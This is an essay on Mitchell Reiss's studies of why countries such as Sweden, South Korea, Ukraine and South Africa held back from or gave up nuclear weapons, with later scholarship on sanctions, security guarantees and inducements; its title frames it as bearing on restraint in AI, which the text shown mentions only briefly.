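# Mitchell Reiss on why countries hold back from nuclear weapons, and what his cases suggest about restraint in AI

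## The two books, their cases and their argument

Mitchell Reiss is an American scholar and diplomat who wrote two comparative studies of nuclear restraint, meaning any decision by a capable country not to build, enlarge or keep nuclear weapons. *Without the Bomb* (1988) is a revision of his Oxford doctoral thesis, and *Bridled Ambition* (1995) followed it. Together the books cover thirteen countries. Reiss's question of why countries hold back has since come up again over advanced artificial intelligence, where companies and governments could also choose not to build something they are able to build.

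Reiss was special assistant to the US National Security Advisor in 1988–89, and from 1992 to 1995 he directed nonproliferation research at the Wilson Center, a Washington institute, according to its biographical page *Mitchell Reiss*. He also advised the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. From 1995 to 1999 he was Assistant Executive Director of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) and its chief negotiator with North Korea. In 38 North's *Steve Bosworth* (2016), a tribute to his superior at KEDO, he recalled that the organization's task was to build two power reactors in North Korea in return for the end of the North's weapons infrastructure. He therefore had a professional stake in the idea that diplomacy can produce restraint, though he took the KEDO post only after doing the research for both books.

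### The forecasts that failed

A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium, and civilian industry handles both. Enrichment plants make reactor fuel, and reactors produce plutonium, which a reprocessing plant can separate from the spent fuel. A country can therefore acquire a latent capability, meaning the materials, plant and skills to build a bomb if its government decides to, while doing little more than generating electricity. Reiss (2004) notes in *The Nuclear Tipping Point* that more than 45 countries without nuclear weapons had civilian nuclear programmes by the end of the 1970s.

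The main legal barrier is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. All members except the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China forgo nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are accounting and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards can detect diversion but cannot stop a determined government, and Article X lets a member withdraw. Bergenäs, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports the complaint that a state could prepare a weapon while inside the treaty and then leave.

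For decades, many analysts expected countries that could build nuclear weapons to do so almost automatically. Ogilvie-White's survey of the field, *Is There a Theory of Nuclear Proliferation?* (1996), describes two schools that Reiss set out to correct. Technological determinists held that technology drove proliferation and that each country would make the bomb as soon as it could. Classical realists, who explain states' actions by their search for power and security, expected threatened states to want their own nuclear deterrent.

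Some of the resulting forecasts look very poor now. In 1976 Lewis Dunn and William Overholt expected a chain of ten countries to follow India by 1995, including Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Argentina and Brazil. Only Pakistan and Israel fit the forecast. In 1980 Charles Kegley based his forecast on economic and technical capacity alone. He erred both by including Spain, Italy and Australia in his list of future nuclear states and by leaving out Iraq, Iran and North Korea, which he thought too backward. He conceded that a model ignoring motives was flawed.

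The most famous forecast, President Kennedy's, was conditional, though Ogilvie-White reports it as a plain prediction of 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. In *The President's News Conference* of 21 March, Kennedy (1963) was defending the talks on a nuclear test ban. He feared that "unless we are successful" in those talks, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a partial ban that August, and the NPT opened for signature five years later. The gap between his numbers and the real ones is therefore weak evidence that he misjudged the danger, and it may equally show that governments acted on it.

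Even so, the gap is real. For the mid-1990s, Reiss counts five states with declared arsenals and three more (Israel, India and Pakistan) suspected of having secret ones.

### Thirteen countries

Only India and South Africa appear in both books. Argentina, Brazil and three successor states of the Soviet Union appear only in the second. The table gives each country's position when the relevant book came out. A cap means that a government stopped its programme at its existing level without dismantling what it had. Rollback means that it gave up its weapons, or a programme heading towards them.

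| Country | *Without the Bomb* (1988) | *Bridled Ambition* (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, South Korea, Japan | never built | not covered |
| Israel | ambiguous | not covered |
| India | ambiguous | capped |
| South Africa | ambiguous | rolled back |
| Pakistan, North Korea | not covered | capped |
| Argentina, Brazil | not covered | rolled back |
| Ukraine, Belarus, Kazakhstan | not covered | inherited and returned |

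Some of these labels are debatable. The publisher describes the nine countries in the 1995 book with the phrase "capped, curtailed, or rolled back", without specifying which verb applies to which country. India and Pakistan are listed under "capped" mostly by elimination, since neither dismantled anything.

A bigger difficulty, which the middle column doesn't show, is that half of the countries in *Without the Bomb* were not strictly without it. By Reiss's own later account, Israel had a nuclear capability by the end of the 1960s, India exploded a device in 1974, and South Africa was secretly building a small arsenal during the 1980s, the decade in which he was writing. Ogilvie-White carefully words Reiss's conclusion as being that many states decided against an *overt* arsenal. For Israel, India and South Africa, he is therefore explaining why a government stopped short of openly deploying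 or declaring weapons, which is a much weaker form of restraint than Sweden's. The reviewer for Publishers Weekly, in *Without the Bomb* (1988), picked out the same theme in Reiss's phrase about "threatening to go nuclear, without actually doing so".

### Four sources of restraint

Reiss's answer in 1988 was that both schools had underestimated what holds governments back. Ogilvie-White summarises his closing chapter under four heads.

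The first restraint is domestic pressure, which comes from the cost of the weapons, opposition among political elites, and environmental risk. The second is bilateral disincentives, meaning the damage a weapons programme would do to relations with a particular state, typically a protector or a supplier. Publishers Weekly calls these bilateral *incentives*, which is compatible with Reiss's term because a patron who can withdraw favours can also grant them. The third is international constraints, which would naturally include the NPT, safeguards and controls on nuclear exports. The last is what Reiss calls "world public opinion", the general disapproval a new nuclear state could expect.

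Reiss argues that these pressures also led leaders and military planners to think that people had exaggerated the advantages of nuclear weapons, and that the weapons did little to help a government get what it wants. These doubts help restraint last, since a government that holds back only because the bomb is expensive or an ally would be angry may reconsider when it grows richer or the ally drifts away.

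Reiss kept the scheme, with changes, in his 2004 chapter. He set the disincentives against four incentives: coercing rivals, security, prestige, and domestic politics (including the self-interest of bureaucracies). He also added technical difficulty to the disincentives and dropped environmental risk.

### Sweden

These pressures are easiest to see in Sweden, because Swedes argued about the bomb for over a decade, much of the time in public. According to a 1988 review in the London Review of Books, Reiss traced Sweden's decision to the different parts of the bureaucracy, the international environment and the implications for defence. The historian Thomas Jonter has since reconstructed the story from Swedish archives, providing an independent check on Reiss's account.

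The Swedish military asked for a study of atomic weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. In 1949 the defence research agency made an agreement with state-controlled AB Atomenergi, which was to build a civilian nuclear programme that could also supply plutonium for weapons. This plan governed the choice of reactor, as Jonter (2019) explains in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which Sweden had in the ground, so it would not depend on American fuel. By 1955 the agency had concluded that a bomb was feasible once it had plutonium, and its scientists were planning for 100 tactical weapons.

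Sweden's commander-in-chief came out publicly for the bomb in 1954. The Conservatives supported him, while the governing Social Democrats split, with their women's federation under Inga Thorsson leading the opposition. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had studied physics and at first favoured the weapon, responded by putting off the decision in 1956 and again in 1958, when parliament funded only "protection" research. This was officially meant to prepare the country against nuclear attack, but the defence research agency went on studying weapon design under that name.

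While he waited, public opinion turned against a Swedish bomb. In 1957, 40 per cent of Swedes supported one and 36 per cent were opposed. By 1965, support had fallen to 17 per cent and opposition had risen to 69 per cent. The armed services also became less keen, because the army and navy expected the air force to take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft.

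American policy also discouraged a Swedish bomb. By 1960 Washington firmly opposed one, and Sweden had come to rely on American missile technology. The United States had also cut the price of enriched uranium, on condition that buyers not use it for weapons. Light-water reactors, which need enriched fuel, now became the cheaper way to make electricity, but their spent fuel is a poorer source of weapons material. Sweden switched to them, and its civilian programme no longer advanced the military one. In 1968 the government signed the NPT. Jonter (2010), in *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968*, judges that Sweden could by then have produced weapons within a few years, although it still lacked a reprocessing plant and a secure supply of heavy water.

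Most of Reiss's list appears in the Swedish case: cost, divided elites, a powerful friend, and the disarmament diplomacy in which Sweden had become prominent. Environmental risk does not visibly figure in Jonter's account. But the four sources are hard to separate. The heavy-water route became prohibitively expensive because Washington had made the alternative cheap, even though its cost looks like a domestic matter. Crediting cost and American pressure with separate shares of the outcome would therefore count the same thing twice.

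Two further elements fit the list less well. The first is Erlander's skill, without which Jonter finds it hard to imagine the reversal. Nobody can test that judgement, but delay clearly helped a good deal too, since it gave opponents ten years to organise. The second is a belief in American protection. An American policy paper of 1960 said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden, as part of a NATO or UN response, if the Soviet bloc attacked it. Jonter finds no evidence that anyone told the Swedes, but their commanders seem to have concluded that the American nuclear umbrella covered them, which made the bomb easier to give up. Sweden has since joined NATO. Samuel (2025), in *Sweden's NATO Accession*, describes two American B-52 bombers flying low over Stockholm in March 2025, and compares the accession to a Brexit without a vote.

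### What the second book added

For *Bridled Ambition*, Reiss interviewed more than 150 officials and obtained documents that governments had kept secret, including a 1992 agreement that Russia forced on Belarus, which set the timetable for the return of nuclear missiles. These sources were valuable because official papers are scarce in this field, as Ogilvie-White complains. Interviews have a weakness, though, because officials want their past decisions to look sensible. South Africa's leaders, for example, called their bombs bargaining chips, but inspectors found signs of research on thermonuclear weapons, which bargaining would hardly have required.

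The second book's cases were also harder, because several governments gave up actual weapons or accepted limits on programmes well under way, whereas Sweden had given up a plan. The book's description stresses that their motives varied. The end of the Cold War removed the original purpose of the Soviet weapons in the successor states, while South Africa's white government was facing the prospect of majority rule. Yet Reiss also suggests more generally, and with warranted caution, that nuclear weapons may have come to look like expensive and dangerous anachronisms.

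In May 1998 India and Pakistan, two of his nine examples, tested nuclear weapons. In 2002, by Reiss's account, North Korea admitted to a secret enrichment programme. In 2004 Reiss acknowledged that Kennedy's nightmare "may yet occur" and reported a widespread concern that the incentives were growing while the disincentives weakened. He also described a danger that his earlier list does not bring out. Restraint in one country depends partly on what its government expects of the others, so if governments come to feel that the spread of nuclear weapons is inevitable, that feeling alone could persuade them that holding back is foolish.

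### Whether the cases generalise

Ogilvie-White counts *Without the Bomb* among the most important books on the domestic causes of proliferation and praises its "bottom-up" analysis. Her brief reservation is that Reiss does not address theoretical issues directly. His reason is that motives for and against the bomb vary from state to state. He argues that it is therefore unwise to generalise, and that an explanation has to start from each country's own domestic and foreign policy. For a policymaker, this means studying every potential nuclear state separately.

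Her own survey largely supports his view. She examines realism, theories built on liberal democracy and open economies, organisational theory and psychology, and finds that none explains the record satisfactorily. India, the world's largest democracy, is a counterexample to the view that liberal democracies cooperate on nuclear restraint, for instance.

But India is also a difficult case for Reiss. Most of the Indian elite opposed nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and so did the head of the country's atomic energy commission from 1966 to 1971, yet India carried out a nuclear explosion in 1974. Because Reiss lists the pressures toward restraint without weighting them, his list is as compatible with India's explosion as with Sweden's restraint. This makes it more useful as a checklist than for predicting which governments will hold back. The choice of cases makes this problem worse because neither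 book includes Britain, France or China as a full case, so readers cannot see whether those countries built weapons despite the same pressures.

Later scholars have been more willing to rank the causes. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite attributes the failure of the 1960s forecasts mainly to a political climate that the United States created. He also warns that many earlier studies of nuclear reversal had problems with their evidence that may have skewed their findings. He proposes that many states are better described as hedging, which means keeping the nuclear option within reach without taking it up. Sweden between 1958 and 1968 fits that description rather well, since its government did not renounce the option until it signed the treaty.

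## Security guarantees, inducements and pressure

Sweden's commanders counted on American protection, although as far as Jonter could discover, nobody had promised it to them. South Korea and Japan did have a security guarantee, which is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, sometimes with its own nuclear weapons. Both had defence treaties with the United States and American troops on their soil. In theory, a guarantee restrains the weaker state in two ways. A state that trusts the promise has less need of its own bomb, and the protector can threaten to leave if the state starts building one anyway.

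The two effects conflict. A threat to leave works only if the ally believes it, but believing it gives the ally a new reason to want the bomb. Even without such a threat, the promise of protection is hard to believe, because keeping it could lead to the destruction of the protector's own cities. Philip Towle, reviewing *Without the Bomb* for the London Review of Books in 1988, raised the usual doubt about whether the Americans would really risk New York for Hamburg.

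### South Korea's programme in the 1970s

Park Chung-hee, the general who ruled South Korea, authorised work on nuclear weapons technology in late 1974, according to a CIA report that the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* summarises. American intelligence detected the programme the same autumn, according to Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*. Park needed plutonium, so his government negotiated to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. *Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers* recounts a June 1975 interview in which he told the Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop its own capability if the United States withdrew its nuclear umbrella.

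Washington used its leverage over Seoul. In a 1975 memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger, Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council staff proposed a draft message warning Seoul that its reprocessing plans could endanger American help with nuclear power, in particular a pending loan for South Korea's second American-built reactor. In a memo held by the National Security Archive, officials also worried that the French plant could weaken support at home for the whole security relationship with South Korea. Canada and France cooperated with the American effort, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the programme that December.

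Towle argues in his review that Seoul instead had leverage over Washington, and that by buying some of the equipment for a bomb it forced President Carter to reverse his decision to withdraw American troops. But Carter took office in January 1977, a month after Park had suspended the programme, so the purchases cannot have been a response to Carter's plan. Knowing that Seoul could restart the programme may have influenced him. He also had other reasons to change his mind, including new intelligence that put North Korea's army well above earlier estimates. Still, Park gave up the reprocessing plant and the troops stayed, which is roughly the bargain that a guarantee implies.

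### Why threatened sanctions work better than imposed ones

South Korea's retreat was unusual. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that American sanctions against existing nuclear weapons programmes succeeded in only three of 22 cases. The failures include Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002. Miller argues that this figure badly understates the effect of sanctions, and the reviewers Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) mostly agree. Governments with the most to fear from sanctions never start a programme, so sanctions fall on those that had already decided to accept them. One of the reviewers, Matthew Fuhrmann, compares relying on this figure to judging a speed limit by counting tickets and ignoring everyone who slowed down.

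On Miller's theory, a threat of sanctions deters a government only if it believes the threat and depends on the United States for trade, aid or troops. Such threats became much more credible in the mid-1970s, when Congress passed laws that committed Washington to punish states for taking certain steps towards a bomb. South Korea and Taiwan had started their weapons programmes before those laws and did not expect the penalties, but backed down when the penalties came.

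To test the theory, Miller compares how dependence on the United States relates to the pursuit of nuclear weapons before and after 1976, and studies the cases of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. The simplest evidence is that no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a weapons programme since the late 1970s, whereas Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started one between 1970 and 1976, when the NPT was already in force.

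Miller's 1976 dividing line coincides with other changes. Julia Macdonald points out that the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to restrict sales at about that time, and Fuhrmann suspects that the line also picks up some of the effect of the NPT. Miller replies that export controls should have held back countries of every alignment, whereas new programmes stopped only among America's friends. He also finds that dependence matters after allowing for NPT membership. These are good answers, but Macdonald also objects that Miller infers what governments feared largely from what they did. That objection is harder to answer, and Miller concedes that he has few documents from inside those governments.

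### South Korea and Japan in 2026

South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, ruled out a South Korean bomb at a press conference in June 2026. His two reasons were that a country so reliant on exports could not survive the sanctions and that Japan and Taiwan would follow, according to Space War's *South Korea should not give up on North's denuclearisation*. His stated fear of sanctions matches Miller's theory and supplies some of the missing evidence, although a president explaining an unpopular policy has reasons to make it sound unavoidable.

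The policy is unpopular. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 people in late August 2026, 65 per cent favoured nuclear weapons and 30 per cent opposed them, Kim Da-un of iNews24 (2026) reported. Even among supporters of Lee's party, 60 per cent were in favour. In the United States, South Korea's protector, 71 per cent of people oppose a South Korean bomb, although 58 per cent support Seoul's plan for nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons, according to The Korea Times' *Majority of Americans support S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026).

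South Korean officials, legislators and experts are much more cautious than the public. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found 75 per cent of them opposed or unsure in a survey published in June 2026. But their caution depends on the alliance. In a 2024 CSIS survey of 175 such people, half of the opponents said they would change sides if the United States abandoned its commitments, NK News reported.

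Japan has more of the means to build a nuclear weapon than South Korea, but less desire for one. It can enrich uranium, its satellite launchers use technology that would also work for missiles, and it owns about 45 tons of plutonium, eight of them stored in Japan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why U.S. Allies in Asia Are Chasing Nuclear Energy and Eyeing Nuclear*. Yet The Star's *Japan, South Korea not for nuclear weapons* (2026), reporting from the CSIS launch, says that about 80 per cent of the public and nearly as many of the elite do not support a bomb. Towle guessed in 1988 that the Japanese might one day want nuclear weapons for status, but the minority who want them now mostly cite doubts about America's long-term commitment.

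CSIS also found that if either country got a bomb, support for one could rise quickly in the other, possibly by more than if America cut its troops. Robert Kelly and Min-hyung Kim, who want South Korea to go nuclear, doubt such chain reactions. In *South Korea's Nuclear Fallout* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), they observe that there are only nine nuclear states after eighty years of nuclear weapons, and that Seoul threatens none of its non-nuclear neighbours. Their first point is weakened by Miller's account, in which American pressure is a large part of the reason there are only nine. If Washington let one ally build a bomb, it would find the next one harder to refuse.

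### Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan

Ukraine had no protector when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, but it had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory. Seyfarth, in *Ukraine's Denuclearization*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles, 44 strategic bombers and about 2,200 warheads to arm them, as well as more than 2,600 shorter-range tactical weapons. The tactical weapons would have been the useful ones against Russia, but the military in Moscow had removed all of them by May 1992.

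Ukraine did not control the remaining weapons. On paper they came under the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose grouping of former Soviet republics, but Russia had operational control and Moscow held most of the launch codes. Soviet engineers had designed the missiles to hit the United States. The warheads were eight years into a permitted service life of twelve, and Ukraine lacked the facilities to maintain them. Ukraine might have solved these problems in time, but Russia would have been strongly tempted to attack before it did.

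Ukraine could use the weapons to bargain. The United States wanted to carry out START, its 1991 treaty with the Soviet Union on cutting long-range nuclear forces, and needed the cooperation of every republic where the missiles were based. Ukraine took on its share of the Soviet obligations in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992. Ukraine's talks with Russia alone then broke down over security. Kyiv wanted a binding treaty, while Moscow would guarantee Ukraine's borders only within the Commonwealth, which Russia dominated.

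The United States joined the talks in August 1993, and on 14 January 1994 the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow. Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling. It was offered inducements, meaning money, fuel, trade or recognition in exchange for restraint. Russia would supply fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations to compensate for the uranium in the warheads, and Washington promised at least $175 million towards dismantling. The United States and the European Union had also made good relations conditional on disarmament. Those relations were perhaps worth more than the money to a new state looking for friends in the West.

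The security part followed on 5 December 1994 in the Budapest Memorandum. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. Ukraine joined the NPT the same day, and by 31 May 1996 it had sent the last warheads to Russia. The Budapest promises were security assurances, which did not oblige the three countries to defend Ukraine. American negotiators kept to the word "assurances" throughout because a "guarantee" would have meant a military commitment like the one NATO members have.

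In 1993 the realist John Mearsheimer predicted that Ukraine would probably keep its nuclear weapons "regardless of what other states say and do", as Ogilvie-White quotes him. Ukraine gave them up, and in 1996 she cited this as a failure of realist theory, adding that Ukraine had since faced no threats to its security. Her point about the theory stands, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Mearsheimer was right about the danger, including his warning that no state would give Ukraine a meaningful security guarantee.

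Since 2022 many commentators have called Ukraine's disarmament a mistake. John Ullyot and Thomas Grant argued that a country that gives up its nuclear weapons loses its strongest leverage, and Ted Carpenter wrote in 2014 that Russia would hardly have taken such risks against a nuclear-armed neighbour. But the historian Mariana Budjeryn argues in *Inheriting the Bomb* that Ukraine never had a serious option to keep the weapons. Responsible Statecraft's *What if Ukraine had kept its nuclear weapons?* sets out her case that Ukraine would have faced isolation, could not afford an industry to maintain the arsenal, and might not have survived as a country.

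The two sides partly answer different questions. Carpenter asks what a working Ukrainian deterrent would have done in 2014, and it could well have kept Russia out. Budjeryn asks whether Ukraine could have turned its 1991 arsenal into a working deterrent. Her evidence on that question is much stronger, because she draws on the Ukrainian government's own deliberations, but it doesn't show that Ukraine got good terms for giving up the arsenal. Other governments will also judge the agreement by how it ended, whatever Ukraine's real options were, and after 2022 a bare assurance will do very little to persuade any of them to hold back.

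Belarus and Kazakhstan bargained less, and Russia quickly reached agreements with both. Russia imposed the agreement with Belarus, a 1992 text that Reiss obtained. The last Soviet warheads left Kazakhstan in 1995 and Belarus in 1996. Kazakhstan has had no nuclear weapons since. Belarus has still not built any of its own, but in 2023 Russia began moving tactical nuclear weapons back into the country, closer to NATO's eastern border. Kuo says in *Nuclear Weapons, Ukraine, and Great Power Competition* that this has narrowed the margin for miscalculation.

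### The caps that failed

India, Pakistan and North Korea had only stopped where they were. American pressure on the first two was intermittent, and Jayita Sarkar, another of Miller's reviewers, lists the exceptions Washington made. The Johnson administration decided in 1966 to do nothing about India's nuclear ambitions, and Carter used waivers to keep supplying India with reactor fuel after Congress tightened the law in 1978. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Carter and then Reagan needed Pakistan's help, so they overlooked its weapons programme and sent it military aid. By the time Washington cut off most of that aid in 1990, Pakistan could build a bomb. India tested on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 May despite American offers of aid if it held back.

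North Korea capped its nuclear programme under a written bargain with the United States, the Agreed Framework of October 1994. It agreed to freeze its plutonium-producing reactor and its reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, let inspectors monitor the freeze and stay in the NPT. In return it would get two light-water reactors, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. The United States also promised formal assurances against nuclear attack and steps towards diplomatic relations. North Korea would finish dismantling the frozen plants only when the new reactors were complete.

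The freeze at Yongbyon held for eight years, which is more than critics of the deal tend to acknowledge. But neither side carried out the rest of the agreement. KEDO, the organization for which Reiss negotiated, did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, and North Korea was meanwhile secretly working on enrichment. After the enrichment dispute became public that autumn, KEDO stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested its first weapon on 9 October 2006.

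Of the nine countries in *Bridled Ambition*, the six that gave up weapons or programmes still have no nuclear weapons of their own, including South Africa, which disarmed without a security guarantee. The three that capped their programmes all later carried out nuclear tests, India for the second time. The obvious reason is that a cap leaves the plant, the material and the scientists in place, so a government can resume work within months. But there is also a selection effect, like the one Miller found with sanctions. Governments that feel seriously threatened by an enemy, as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea did, are the ones that refuse to go further than a cap, so a tougher agreement might not have held them either.

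Reiss suggested that governments were coming to see nuclear weapons as anachronisms. His suggestion therefore fits two-thirds of his cases, mostly the countries with the least use for a bomb. Levite, writing after the South Asian tests, was more cautious, accepting that some of the states holding back might resume their programmes if conditions changed.

### Whether better rewards would have held them

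Andrew Coe, who also reviewed Miller's book, thinks scholars have underrated rewards. In his view, a reward should work under the same conditions as a sanction. It has to be large enough, and the government has to believe it will get the reward only if it stops its weapons program. Pakistan expected American help whether it stopped or not, so the offer gave it no reason to stop. Miller largely accepts this, and suggests that a stronger formal alliance might have been enough for Pakistan. The Agreed Framework had the opposite weakness, because North Korea could reasonably doubt that the reactors would arrive.

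In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), Rupal Mehta argues that a government is most likely to give up a nuclear weapons program when it faces the threat of sanctions and can also accept a reward that saves face at home, especially if military force remains a possibility. South Korea in 1976 fits the combination of threat and reward well, since Park risked losing a loan and possibly an alliance, and kept both by giving way. The case doesn't support the point about force, because Washington was very unlikely to use it against an ally.

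Iran is now the main test of whether force can stop a country from seeking nuclear weapons. Albertson, Amato and colleagues record that the United States and Israel struck its nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist on nuclear policy, told Russia Matters in 2026 that the war had greatly increased Iran's incentive to build a bomb and made it more likely to have one within a decade. Mehta's argument concerns a threat held in reserve beside an offer, so this does not refute it. A government that expects an attack whatever it does has nothing to gain by stopping, and neither did Pakistan when it expected the aid anyway. Bunn is still willing to bet that there will be only nine nuclear states in ten years, partly because breaking the NPT brings sanctions and a cut-off of nuclear supplies.

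South Korea's Lee wants to try the sequence again with North Korea. According to Kim (2026), in *South Korea's Lee tells AP he wants step-by-step approach to North Korea's*, he proposes to halt the North's nuclear programme first, then reduce the arsenal and finally dismantle it, with political and economic concessions at each step. The first step would be another cap. The North sees its weapons as the only guarantee of the regime's survival and has so far refused to discuss one.

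## Changes of leadership and of threat

South Africa gave up its bombs without a security guarantee or payment, and most governments did not know for certain that it had the bombs. Since it made no bargain like those that disarmed Ukraine, its reasons must lie in what changed inside the country and around it. The same is true of Argentina and Brazil, which ended their nuclear rivalry largely by themselves.

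### Six bombs

Reiss wrote *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (Foreign Affairs, 1993) with J. W. de Villiers, who chaired the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, and Roger Jardine, who coordinated science policy for the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement that was about to win power. The article begins with the uranium that South Africa mined and sold to the American and British weapons programmes. By 1969 the country was ready to build a pilot enrichment plant outside Pretoria. The minister of mines approved preliminary research on nuclear explosives in 1971, and in 1974 Prime Minister John Vorster authorised the development of a device and funding for a test site. Officially, the explosives were for peaceful work such as mining excavation.

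In August 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed the site in the Kalahari desert where engineers were preparing a test without fissile material. Moscow alerted Washington, several governments protested, and Vorster abandoned the test. The enrichment plant produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1978. In October 1978 the government approved a strategy for using the bomb without dropping it, though Long and Grillot's *Ideas, Beliefs, and Nuclear Policies* (2000) dates the approval to April.

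The strategy had three phases. In the first, South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. In the second, if it was threatened with attack, it would privately tell Western governments, chiefly the United States, about the weapons. In the third, if they still did not step in, it would announce the arsenal or test a bomb underground. P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989, expected this to work. "Once we set this thing off, the Yanks will come running," he said, according to *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a study of why foreign pressure on South Africa failed.

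South Africa had completed six devices by 1989 and was working on a seventh. Each held 50 to 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and would have exploded with a force of 10 to 18 kilotons, roughly that of the Hiroshima bomb. Officials stored the parts in separate vaults, and assembling a device took four codes, one of which only the head of government knew. The government put the cost of the whole programme at about 750 million rand, less than half a per cent of defence spending. The ANC suspected the real cost was much higher, but cost still did not restrain South Africa as it had restrained Sweden.

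F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, after a stroke had weakened Botha. He immediately asked a committee of experts whether to keep the weapons, and in November he approved its advice to dismantle them all. Technicians started taking the bombs apart in July 1990 and finished a year later, while an auditor reported directly to de Klerk. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk did not tell parliament that South Africa had once had them until 24 March 1993.

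### Three models and a warning

Scholars have explained this reversal in several ways, and Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, offers a useful way to sort their explanations. In his security model, a state builds the bomb when it faces a serious military threat, especially a nuclear one, that it cannot meet by other means. It holds back when it faces no such threat or when an ally promises to protect it.

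In the domestic politics model, nuclear weapons benefit particular groups inside the state, such as nuclear scientists, parts of the armed forces or politicians who need votes. These groups form a coalition and use foreign threats to justify the weapons they already want. The state holds back when that coalition loses power.

In the norms model, nuclear weapons are symbols, like flags or national airlines. Governments want them if they seem like something a modern state should have, and avoid them if respectable states are expected to do without. Sagan adds that such norms spread through the power of strong states as well as through persuasion.

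Sagan's best case for the domestic model is India's nuclear explosion of 1974, which Reiss's list of restraints could not explain. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi decided on the test with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. Her defence minister reportedly learned of it ten days beforehand, and her foreign minister had 48 hours' notice. She was facing a recession, riots and a rail strike, and her public support rose by a third in the month after the explosion. Sagan concedes that there is no firm evidence of her motives. But the test is hard to explain as a response to danger, because India waited ten years after China's first test and acted less than three years after defeating Pakistan.

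Sagan also criticises a habit he finds throughout the literature. When a government has built the bomb, scholars work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it, and when a government has given it up, they look for a threat that must have faded. They can nearly always find a plausible threat, so finding one proves little.

Reiss's own article is open to this criticism. It lists the collapse of the Soviet Union and the independence of Namibia among the changes of the late 1980s that made the deterrent superfluous. But de Klerk approved the dismantling in November 1989, four months before Namibia became independent and two years before the Soviet Union dissolved. Reiss also writes that the 1989 committee worried about UN inspections in Iraq, which did not begin until 1991. Sagan groups the article with analyses that focus largely on threats, but considers Reiss's chapter in *Bridled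 Ambition* more balanced. *Out of (South) Africa* (Horton 1999) reports that Reiss by then regarded de Klerk's leadership as pivotal.

### Why de Klerk disarmed

The security explanation is stronger than that chronology makes it look. De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had built the bomb out of fear of Soviet expansion and of the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975. In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement in New York for the Cubans to leave and Namibia to become independent. The main danger de Klerk described was therefore receding well before he took office.

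It explains the start of the programme less well. Research began in 1971, and Vorster gave his approval a year before the Cubans came. A military coup in Portugal in April 1974 had opened the way to left-wing governments in Angola and Mozambique, and van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, treat 1974 as the turning point. So fear may have influenced Vorster, but it can hardly explain the earlier research, which Sagan attributes to scientists and the mining industry.

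It was also unclear what the bombs were for. Long and Grillot point out that South Africa's conventional forces were much stronger than its neighbours', while using a nuclear weapon against Soviet forces would have invited devastating retaliation. The gravest threat to white rule came from the country's own black majority. Long and Grillot quote Reiss's conclusion "that nuclear bombs were developed without a strategic rationale". In their view, white leaders saw South Africa as part of the West, built the bomb to blackmail the West into protecting it, and gave the bomb up once it had become an obstacle to rejoining. This explains why the strategy was aimed at Washington. But white leaders' self-image hardly changed in forty years, so it cannot explain why policy changed in 1989. Long and Grillot's account still has to include the end of the Cold War and the arrival of de Klerk.

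The months between the New York agreement and de Klerk's election allow a rough test of how much the leader mattered. The threat was shrinking, but Botha was still president and the programme carried on. South Africa paid for new weapons facilities in 1988 and 1989 and built another warhead in 1989. De Klerk began to reverse course within weeks of his election. The test is imperfect because Botha's illness had left it unclear who was in charge, and a healthy Botha might eventually have reached the same conclusion as de Klerk.

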